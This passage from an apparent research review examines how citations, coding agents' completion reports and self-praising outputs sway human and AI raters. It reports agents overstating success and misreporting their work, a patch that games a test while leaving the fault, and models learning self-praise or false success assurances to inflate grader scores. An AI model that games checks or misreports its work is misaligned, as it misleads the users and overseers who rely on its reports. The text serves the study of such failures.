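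In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 203 researchers what made it hard to check whether a citation supports a claim. Lack of time was the most common answer, at 87.7%, and 63.1% had trouble finding the exact statement in the source. Fewer than 5% of the people they invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

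These obstacles fit the worked model, since both make checking take more effort. However, reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them, whereas a rater in the model checks less as her trust rises. Some reviewers may take citations more seriously than others, which could explain why they reported both more trust and more checking.

### Votes for more citations

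The largest set of votes comes from Search Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and choose the answer they prefer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. They added the difference in citation count to the Bradley–Terry formula and found that answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equal, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

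The researchers then used an AI model to compare claims in about 800 conversations with the pages cited for them. The model labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

A reward model that learned from these votes would give irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier training example, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would multiply an answer's odds by about 18, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would multiply them by about 15. The policy would therefore lose little by citing a page that doesn't support its claim.

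But citation count may also reflect real quality. A model that searches more widely may find better information and cite more pages. For one model on the site, the version that retrieved more web text won 63.9% of its comparisons, compared with 57.6% for the version that retrieved less. Longer answers also won more often. They tend to contain more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind, which may partly explain why irrelevant citations did so well. If contradictions were rare, the sample may also have been too small to show that they reduced an answer's votes.

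A separate test partly supports this reply. Miroyan and colleagues compared the same model with and without web search on a general chat site. The version with search won 143 comparisons and lost 156, with 245 ties, so it had no overall advantage. On factual questions, however, voters preferred it. The citations were hidden, so search must have improved the answers in some other way that voters noticed.

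In Search Arena, models that reasoned before answering generally won more votes while citing fewer sources, so citation count is at best a rough guide to quality. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational and leave the link between citations and factual accuracy to future work. We can't tell from the votes how much of the preference is for the citations themselves.

### Citations assigned at random

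An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly adding citations to finished answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers' website cut each answer to at most three sentences, then added zero, one or five citations. Some people's citations linked to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others' linked to pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

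Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could be chance. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, which would leave a gain of only about 0.13. They concluded that even random citations raise trust, but their data support this only weakly because a gain that small could easily be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

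It is also unclear why random citations did worse. The website showed citations as bare numbers, and people saw a page's address only if they moved the mouse over its number, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Otherwise, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. When people looked at random citations, average trust was 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Looking at one answer in ten would lower average trust by only about 0.06, much less than the 0.27 difference. Trust in later answers also didn't fall after someone had looked at a random citation. Much of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

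People who looked at citations more often also trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that looking reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues didn't assign anyone to look, so people may have looked because they already doubted an answer. Answers whose random citations people had looked at scored slightly lower than answers with no citations, though the difference could be due to chance. A random citation may stop helping once someone sees where it leads, but there were too few such cases to tell.

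Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. They used Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines, and kept the text the same for everyone. Adding references raised trust and made people more willing to share the answers. It made no difference whether the references were valid, broken or invented. Because the text didn't change, better answers can't explain this result.

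However, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, and the vaccine question, the closest to the blood-pressure example, was not one of them. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results. Some extra clicking is unsurprising because references add links to click, but the extra time counts against the idea that references increased trust by saving effort. Participants also faced no penalty that checking could have helped them avoid. The experiment is good evidence that citations make results seem more accurate, but it doesn't show that they save raters time.

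Citations can raise people's trust in an AI and still improve their judgment if they check the sources. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI's answers more credible. People who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, although they still accepted some wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same work and reports that citations were associated with less overreliance.

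Both randomised experiments separate the effect of citations from the quality of the answer, but they measured trust, not votes. A developer could measure the effect on votes by taking answers from a site like Search Arena and randomly removing their citations or replacing them with irrelevant ones. Any change in the votes would be due to the citations.

### Making citations cheap to check

The planted-error test can show whether a citation format helps raters find mistakes. A developer could change the dose in an answer so it no longer matches the cited label, or keep the right dose but cite a page that doesn't mention it. Some raters would see only a link, and others would see a quotation and its location. The test should also include accurate but misleading quotations, such as one that gives the usual dose but omits the next sentence, which halves it for patients with kidney disease. Otherwise,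 a quotation format could pass even if it made raters less likely to read the surrounding text.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a similar test with facts that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta. Participants checked the answers against the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an AI's explanation of why the answer was right. They were faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article and about as accurate. They were also faster with the explanations, but they caught fewer errors. By the planted-error test, the paragraphs made checking easier and the explanations only made it seem easier.

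In this experiment, a keyword search chose the paragraphs by comparing the answer with the article. The paragraphs may work less well if the policy chooses them, because a policy trained for approval could select quotations that favour its answer, as one did in the reading task about robots and aliens. A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate program choose the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues also suggest that people may need the whole source to check more complex answers accurately.

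Exact quotations save time because the reader doesn't have to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed people as they checked whether citations supported sentences in AI answers. Sentences that paraphrased the source took over 40% longer to check than sentences that quoted it. When GPT-4 wrote an answer first and a separate tool added citations afterwards, checking took about three times as long as with quotations, and the citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences that needed them. The study didn't plant errors, so it doesn't show whether people catch as many mistakes with the quicker format.

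Citations can also point to the steps behind a result. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot linked its claims about data to the analysis that produced them. With these links, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation, whereas citations that merely looked reassuring would have raised both ratings.

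Raters may still prefer formats that are harder to check. People in Worledge and colleagues' study rated answers as more useful the further the answers moved from direct quotation. One question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The system that quoted its sources listed four facts about the films and their directors and left the reader to draw the conclusion. A system that kept less closely to its sources' wording answered no and named each director's nationality. Training on ratings of usefulness would favour the second answer, even though its citations take longer to check.

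## Coding agents' reports that work is finished and tested

A coding agent that works on a task for an hour leaves a long record of the files it changed, the commands it ran and their output. It also writes a short report, often ending with a claim that everything works. A programmer who wasn't watching can read the report in a minute, and she will often read it instead of the record. This probably saves her more effort than anything else in delegated programming. An agent that skips a permission request, by comparison, saves her a few seconds.

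Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that later agents also rely on earlier reports when they resume a task. If the programmer accepts a false claim, it may never be checked again.

### Reports compared with the record

Yang and colleagues used *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents that includes the agents' commands and changes. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports about work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record up to that point, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful, regardless of intent, if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established.

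Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be from about 33% to 42%. It could also be higher, because the researchers couldn't settle every claim and counted only those they could show to be unfaithful. The programmers had all chosen to publish their logs, so the share may be different for work inside companies. The researchers also counted a wrong file total the same as a false claim that a repair works.

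Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
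| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent said a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, although the user's trial run had printed one |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was already part of a change that had gone into the project an hour before the fix existed |

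Overstated success has a large share, 69.3%, partly because the researchers found only the false claims that users caught. Users soon notice that a button doesn't work, but they may never learn that an explanation was wrong. The false claims they miss may therefore differ from the ones they catch.

In one case, a user's server kept failing because its database had no tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded every instruction for creating a table because each block of instructions began with a comment, a note meant for human readers.

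The agent had made the edit, so anyone who checked the report by looking for the new calls in the code would have found them. Restarting the server was a better check because it took little effort and exposed the error at once.

### What a false report costs

In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back against agents' output in 45.7% of turns. Agents seldom correct themselves unless users object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied misunderstandings and failures of all kinds in real sessions. Where the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the user had explicitly objected in 91% of cases, and the agent had corrected itself in only 3%.

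Yang and colleagues measured how long it took to resolve a false claim after a user challenged it. On average, it took 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded time. The median was 5.57 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the average. The recorded time covers the agent's responses and commands, including waits, but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it measures how long the agent was busy better than how long the user worked.

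These figures allow a rough comparison between the time lost to false reports and the time saved by not checking. Suppose a user loses 12.71 minutes whenever a report contains a false claim, and a check beforehand would have prevented the loss. Since 37% of reports are affected, she loses an average of about 4.7 minutes per report if she trusts them all. If a check takes ten minutes, skipping it saves her a net 5.3 minutes per report, so in the terms of the worked model she gains from trusting the report even if she knows how often reports contain false claims.

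If a check takes only three minutes, a rater ought to make it. But a confident report might deceive her into thinking that only 10% of reports contain a false claim. She would then skip the check, expecting to save 1.7 minutes, but would actually lose 1.7.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking many reports. Some false claims are too minor to follow up, and somebody had to do part of the follow-up work anyway. In the database case, the tables were missing whether or not the user believed the report. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues could only measure the effects of false claims that users noticed. One agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered an older version. A user who believed that might rely on a fix that wasn't running.

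### Passing tests and unfinished work

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents from written requirements. The coding agents could practise on a few example cases, and the researchers then tested the resulting agents on cases the coding agents hadn't seen. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the records and found that the records contradicted nine. In all nine, the coding agent claimed to have finished the work. The records contradicted none of the reports in which a coding agent admitted partial failure.

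This 15% is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37%, but it covers only claims of completion that the record contradicts, not every unsupported statement. The errors may all have gone in one direction simply because so much of the work failed. On tasks that involved building an agent from scratch, the best coding agent averaged 19.1 out of 100. When so much work fails, errors in the reports are likely to be false claims of success rather than false admissions of failure, whatever caused them.

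Even an accurate report could have misled a customer, because eleven of the finished agents scored at least 90 on the practice cases but averaged only 9.9 on the unseen ones. Reading the code wouldn't have helped much either. With the weakest coding agent excluded, an AI judge's average score for the code was 44.2 when the finished agent scored zero on the unseen cases and 45.8 when it scored higher.

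*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces how a test can pass while the fault remains. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text briefly before sending it, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In part of Django, this command did nothing. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then looked for any sign that a flush had happened.

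One model left the flush command broken but made every write trigger a flush automatically. The test passed, and the model reported a fix. Gao then cleared the evidence of earlier flushes just before calling the command, and the repair failed. The change also caused an error when writing to an output that has no flush command, which had worked before.

A user who opened the log to verify this report would have seen that the test did pass. The log makes the report easier to check, but it can't expose an error that the test misses. Gao's example is a single patch, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

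In another of Gao's experiments, models had to say what a test record established. All 122 verdicts they gave were right, but 16 of the responses misstated the facts and 11 others claimed more than the record supported. A report can therefore be correct that a test passed and still overstate what the record shows.

### Scrutiny of AI-written code

An agent's work on a shared project usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the code. This reviewer resembles a paid rater more than the agent's user does, because she often checks the work on other people's behalf.

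Some programmers think polished code makes reviewers careless. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. One writer said that reviewers of polished code "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". Agarwal and colleagues used such remarks to build a theory that a polished appearance lowers reviewers' attention and scepticism raises it. They present the theory as claims for others to test.

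Records of actual reviews give some support. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

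Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, so better code from the agents could produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't measure the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. Among agents' accepted pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones.

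Reviewers mostly say that they are stricter with AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Of these, 50.9% said they scrutinised complicated logic more strictly when AI wrote it, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Only 15.0% said they would trust an AI's output because its tests passed. When ranking how they spend their review time, respondents also placed reading the description lower and running the code higher for AI-written changes. If they really work this way, they are less willing to accept a report in place of the work when AI wrote the code.

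*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar reluctance. For every kind of change in the survey, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when automated checks had passed. The order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated the gap. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) adds some evidence from behaviour, finding that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-written code. They may have been stricter, or the code may have had more problems.

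People can sincerely report that they checked code more thoroughly when they read it no more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% on more complex code, and many said they had reviewed them more thoroughly. Yet their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length as on unlabelled code, which suggests that they read no more closely. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

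A survey asks about AI-written code in general, next to a question about human-written code. A reviewer who is wary of AI may still check a particular change less carefully when she is busy and the change looks fine. People who answer surveys about code review may also be more careful than most reviewers.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by varying the code or its label. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers received AI-written solutions with or without comments. The comments affected how much of the code they adopted, whatever their expertise. Comments can help programmers understand code, so this alone doesn't show that they were less careful. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no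 clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The effect of complexity fits the worked model, in which people check less as checking becomes harder, though complexity could also make a check less likely to succeed.

### Whether training is responsible

Tang and colleagues suggest that one explanation for agents overstating their success is that training has rewarded it. Current rewards may favour code that passes tests and replies that make the work sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

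In 20,574 sessions, the researchers identified 16,118 episodes where a user objected to what an agent had done. The agent had inaccurately reported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. From February 2025 to April 2026, problems became less common overall, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

The share of objections about false reports can grow even when the number of false reports falls. If objections fell from 100 to 80 while the share about false reports rose from 20% to 23%, the number about false reports would fall from 20 to about 18. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing it. In nearly half the episodes with inaccurate reports, Tang and colleagues couldn't tell the cause from the conversation.

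Tang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues show that agents overstate their work, but neither group compared models trained with different rewards, so their studies only suggest that training is the cause. Agents may also overstate their work because they cannot run the finished program or because they lose track of a requirement during a long session.

The worked model gives a reason to suspect that training leads agents to overstate their work. A report that lists what still needs testing gives the user more work, while "Done" lets her move on. If she doesn't check the work, she will probably rate "Done" higher. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its code alone and the other for accurate reports as well. If the rewards cause the overstatement, the second copy should overstate its work less often.

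Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the reports by comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same work. The overcautious report matters because an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could do well by leaving out real achievements.

### Reports tied to logs

Yang and colleagues also propose that agents link each claim of completion to its evidence. The report would give the version of the code, the test conditions, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. In one case, an agent tested a plugin for the program OpenCode with a stand-in for part of the real system, then reported that the plugin should "start normally". It hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that a better report would have given the test result and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user would then have known what to check.

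A log, like a citation, can also reassure people without helping them. Another agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code but kept only one line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean". Yang and colleagues argue that showing this line beside the claim would have revealed that the tool had finished running but had not established that the code was free of errors. But many users would probably read the line as confirmation. The tool can print the same line when it has found errors, so users would need the full output.

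How such reports affect users' decisions remains to be tested. A researcher could use the planted-error test here too, by inserting false claims into accurate reports and seeing whether users catch more of them, or catch them faster, when the reports link to logs.

Software can take over part of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with the record. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. Its macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%. The same model scored 80.42% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Their published rates imply these counts:

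| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector would flag about one claim per report, and nine in ten flags would be right. About 3% of the claims it doesn't flag are unfaithful, compared with 21% of all claims. Checking an unflagged claim is therefore only about a sixth as likely to reveal an unfaithful one as checking a claim at random, so a user who weighs the effort of checking would concentrate on the flagged claims.

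FaithDetector may do less well outside this test. Yang and colleagues designed it around their own categories and judged it against their own annotations, so the detector and the annotations could share mistakes. They also left out claims that couldn't be settled from the record, which a user would still have to check herself. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Such training would favour false claims like the 63 that FaithDetector missed.

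## Outputs that vouch for themselves to AI graders

FaithDetector is itself an AI grader, and such graders now do much of the rating that people used to do. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) calls training on a model's own evaluations "a central recipe" for improving language models without human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes AI graders' expanding role in programming, from judging code changes to building datasets. AI graders are also cheap. In experiments in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an AI review of a code change cost between a fifth of a cent and 12 cents on average. By comparison, three minutes of a Bard rater's time cost 70 cents.

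An AI grader's effort is limited, even though it doesn't get tired. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and the developer chooses how much work they do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has five effort levels, with medium as the default. The level affects how long the model reasons, how often it uses tools such as a test program, and how much it writes. The amount of reasoning also varies within a level, because at lower levels the model can skip reasoning on problems it judges to be simple. An output that looks simple may therefore get less checking.

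### What remains of the payment

A human rater who skips a check keeps the minutes she saves. An AI grader has no wage and no free time, so it keeps nothing. The saving goes to the developer, who pays for the computing and also bears the loss if the output is wrong. Saved effort is therefore no longer a side transfer. If $D$ is the developer's loss from a false approval and $p$ the true accuracy, a check is worth buying when

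$$c < d(1-p)D$$

This is the earlier checking condition with the developer's own loss replacing the rater's expected penalty. Setting the effort too low is a budgeting mistake by the developer, not a case of someone bribing its grader.

An output can still deceive an AI grader, because a feature that makes it look right can raise its score whether or not the grader gains anything. A grader at a low setting may also approve a program without running it. The payment analogy would fit somewhat better if a developer had trained the grader to keep its reviews short, because the grader would then have been rewarded for skipping work. Even so, the reward would have come from the developer rather than the output.

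One result suggests that AI graders don't avoid effort the way people do. In the worked model, a rater who has to write up each rejection rejects less often. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found the opposite when six AI models reviewed short programs. The models rejected 10.6% of programs labeled correct when they had to give only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Some of those programs turned out to have real faults, and correcting the labels lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. This isn't a clean test of effort, because asking for a fix may itself suggest that something is broken.

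### An assistant that praised its own answers

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a chat assistant with very little human labelling. They started from Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and had the model compare pairs of its own responses according to written principles, such as being concise. They used these comparisons, together with existing preference datasets, to train a reward model that scores a response given the request and a few principles. They then trained the assistant to score higher, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point.

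In early runs, the assistant learned to praise its own answers, give general advice instead of a concrete solution, and add unrequested examples after solving a maths problem. Sun and colleagues say the self-praise was frequent but give no count.

The researchers measured how far praise could sway the reward model. They used pairs of responses from which people had already chosen the better one. Given principles about helpfulness, the reward model made the same choice as people on 72.1% of pairs. The researchers then added a passage that began "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and went on to call the response helpful, accurate and safe. Agreement fell to 17.3%, which means the praise reversed at least 54.8% of the model's choices. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they must have added the praise to the responses people had rejected.

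| Reward model | Agreement with people, ordinary pairs | Agreement with people, praise added |
|---|---|---|
| Existing preference data, no written principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Principles about helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Principles against commenting on one's own response | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The praise had much less effect on the version without written principles. It may have worked so well on the other version because it resembled the principles the reward model was applying.

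Saved effort can't explain why self-praise raised the score. The reward model processes each response once and outputs a number, so it does the same work whether or not the response includes self-praise.

The fix was to give the reward model one more principle, that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. This needed no new training data, and Sun and colleagues found this kind of fix markedly effective. However, the 89.8% in the last row overstates the improvement. In that test, the praise appeared only in the worse response, so a reward model could score well just by penalising the praise. On ordinary pairs, agreement was slightly lower than before. The praise was also always the same passage, so the test doesn't show whether the principle would work against subtler praise.

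### A simulator that reported success

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a more recent case, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict what a computer would return after an agent's action, such as the text a command would print or the next screen on a phone. Developers can then use these models as simulators to train agents without real machines.

In the last stage of training, an AI grader scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average, multiplied by five, gave a score of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave either 0 or 25. The grader's score made up 90% of the reward and the program's score 10%.

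The simulator learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the grader's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team gives no figure for the size of the effect.

These assurances are harder to deal with than an assistant's self-praise because real programs print similar messages, so a principle against them would also penalise a simulator for correctly predicting one. An agent trained in the simulator might also learn from false assurances that an action works when it would fail on a real machine.

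The Qwen Team made three changes. The grader now receives only the prediction, so the simulator can't sway the grader with praise in its reasoning. The grader's instructions separate content that has one correct value from content that can vary, and where only an exact match counts, assurances get no credit. The program's check determines part of the reward, and wording can't affect that part.

That last part, the program's score, has little weight in the reward. Suppose a false prediction with an assurance gets the full 25 from the grader and 0 from the program. Its reward is 22.5, while a correct prediction that gets 20 from the grader and 25 from the program has a reward of only 20.5. The program's score can offset about 2.8 points of inflation in the grader's score. Beyond that, the false prediction still gets the higher reward, so much of the protection has to come from the other two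 changes.

Self-endorsement of this kind can also arise without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions to earn better scores. The software learned which phrasing the grader scored highly but added no substance.

### Wrong answers that convince without praise

Zhou's experiment provides the kind of figures missing from the Qwen Team's account, though the models' outputs won approval without any obvious self-praise. Small models answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed their reasoning, so most of their answers were wrong. Each model then marked its own answers without an answer key, and training made the approved ones more likely.

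In the main experiment, the grader approved 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so the wider gap in the main experiment came from training on the grader's verdicts.

After training, the approved wrong answers were shorter and cleanly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled graders that were not used in the training. A model from Google's Gemma family approved 76% of wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, and the approval rate of one from Meta's Llama family rose from 48% to 57%. Even when approval required three graders from different families to agree, 55% of the trained model's wrong answers passed.

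Telling the grader to work out the problem again made little difference, and it still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the rate fell to 1.2%. The grader then has to do the check before it gives a verdict, so it can't skip the check because an answer looks convincing. This method needs a short final answer that the grader can compare with its own, and medical advice and most programs don't have one.

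The low accuracy made the effect look unusually large. If 80% of answers are wrong, approval can exceed accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but if only 15% are wrong, the gap can't exceed 15. When Zhou let the models reason, they were right 76–88% of the time and the gap was 9 to 12.5 points.

### Code reviewers at three effort settings

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues varied the graders' effort directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. Coding agents had written the patches for Django. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

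| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low, medium, high effort) | Share accepted | Mean cost per review, cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 37, 26, 25 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 4.4, 9.5, 12.0 |
| Sonnet | 36, 33, 27 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2.3, 2.7, 4.7 |
| Haiku | 43, 35, 28 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 |

At low effort, Opus ran no test in 23 of its 90 reviews, and Sonnet ran none in 34. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet and Haiku kept improving up to high effort, though Shen and colleagues had registered only the Opus comparisons in advance. Reasoning also seems to matter across models, since *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that fairly small models that reason can judge code better than much larger ones that don't.

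The extra checking costs little. About one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, moving Opus from low to medium effort pays if a false approval costs the developer more than about $1.50. Moving it from medium to high pays above about $8, although that figure rests on a difference of one patch, which could easily be chance. The worked model assumes a loss of $20 per false approval, so both steps would be worthwhile.

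Skipped checks explain only some of the false approvals. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong. It approved another 31 wrong patches after at least some reasoning. It skipped the reasoning on 34% of the correct patches but only 11% of the wrong ones, so it tended to skip where checking was less needed.

Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their feedback described the fault that made the patch wrong. This resembles ex post collusion, but these reviewers described the fault where the developer could read it. They may have concluded that the fault was outside the patch's scope.

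They may often have been right about that. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not call for the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The request clearly called for that behaviour in only six cases. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of these six patches, and Haiku accepted two. Six patches are very few, and an AI model classified the patches after the results were known. Still, the 45–78% range probably overstates how often the reviewers approved code that did not do what was requested.

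Nobody had optimized these patches to win over a reviewer, so the study measures the effect of the grader's effort, not of self-endorsement. Shen and colleagues plan to vary a note from the patch's author in a later study. If low effort makes a grader easier to reassure, a note claiming that the patch works should raise false approvals most at the low-effort setting.

### Graders that resist reassurance

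Changing only the wording of the evidence can flip an AI verifier's verdict. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports a test in which this changed all 90 verdicts. But not every reassuring statement works. Farrag cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two AI graders that a patch had passed all its tests did not significantly affect their judgments.

Some graders are also very good at finding faults. The six models in Farrag's own experiment accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. Shen and colleagues' reviewers did far worse, largely because their task was harder. Farrag used short, self-contained programs, most with planted faults, while every wrong patch Shen and colleagues used had already passed a set of tests.

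Strict graders can also reject correct work. Farrag describes a study of 12 models that reviewed designs for computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that an AI grader rejected 43.5% of 504 patches that had passed tests for the original bug. Many of the rejected patches were incomplete or didn't address the cause of the bug, but for five of them the grader cited compilation errors even though the patches had run and passed the tests.

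Counting how often a reviewer runs something, as Shen and colleagues did, can overstate how much it has checked. Farrag also had a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 programs, with permission to run them. It issued commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program, not the one it was judging. It accepted no faulty programs and rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

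A grader's strictness on ordinary outputs also doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist exploitation in training. In Zhou's experiments, a Llama model that marked its own answers strictly was harder to exploit than the Qwen models. But the strictest of three Qwen graders approved 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% afterwards, the highest final rate of the three.

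## Paying and auditing raters so that skipping checks does not pay

A developer can set an AI grader's effort directly, but must give a human rater a reason to check. Economists treat this as a contract design problem. The principal (here, the developer) can't see whether the supervisor (the rater) checked, so it sets the pay for each kind of report.

### Why an empty report should pay less

In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A supervisor who doesn't monitor has no evidence, so she sends an empty report. An honest supervisor sometimes sends one too, because a check can find nothing, and the principal can't tell the two apart. The principal can counter this by widening the gap between the supervisor's pay for an empty report and her pay for one with evidence about the agent's productivity. If she agrees not to monitor, she gives up her chance of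 the higher wage.

If monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce evidence, the principal doesn't need to give the monitor a separate incentive to look, because a contract that stops her from misreporting what she finds already makes looking worthwhile. This is roughly the case for a rater who can confirm a dose in twenty seconds by following a link, but not for one who has to search a 60-page document.

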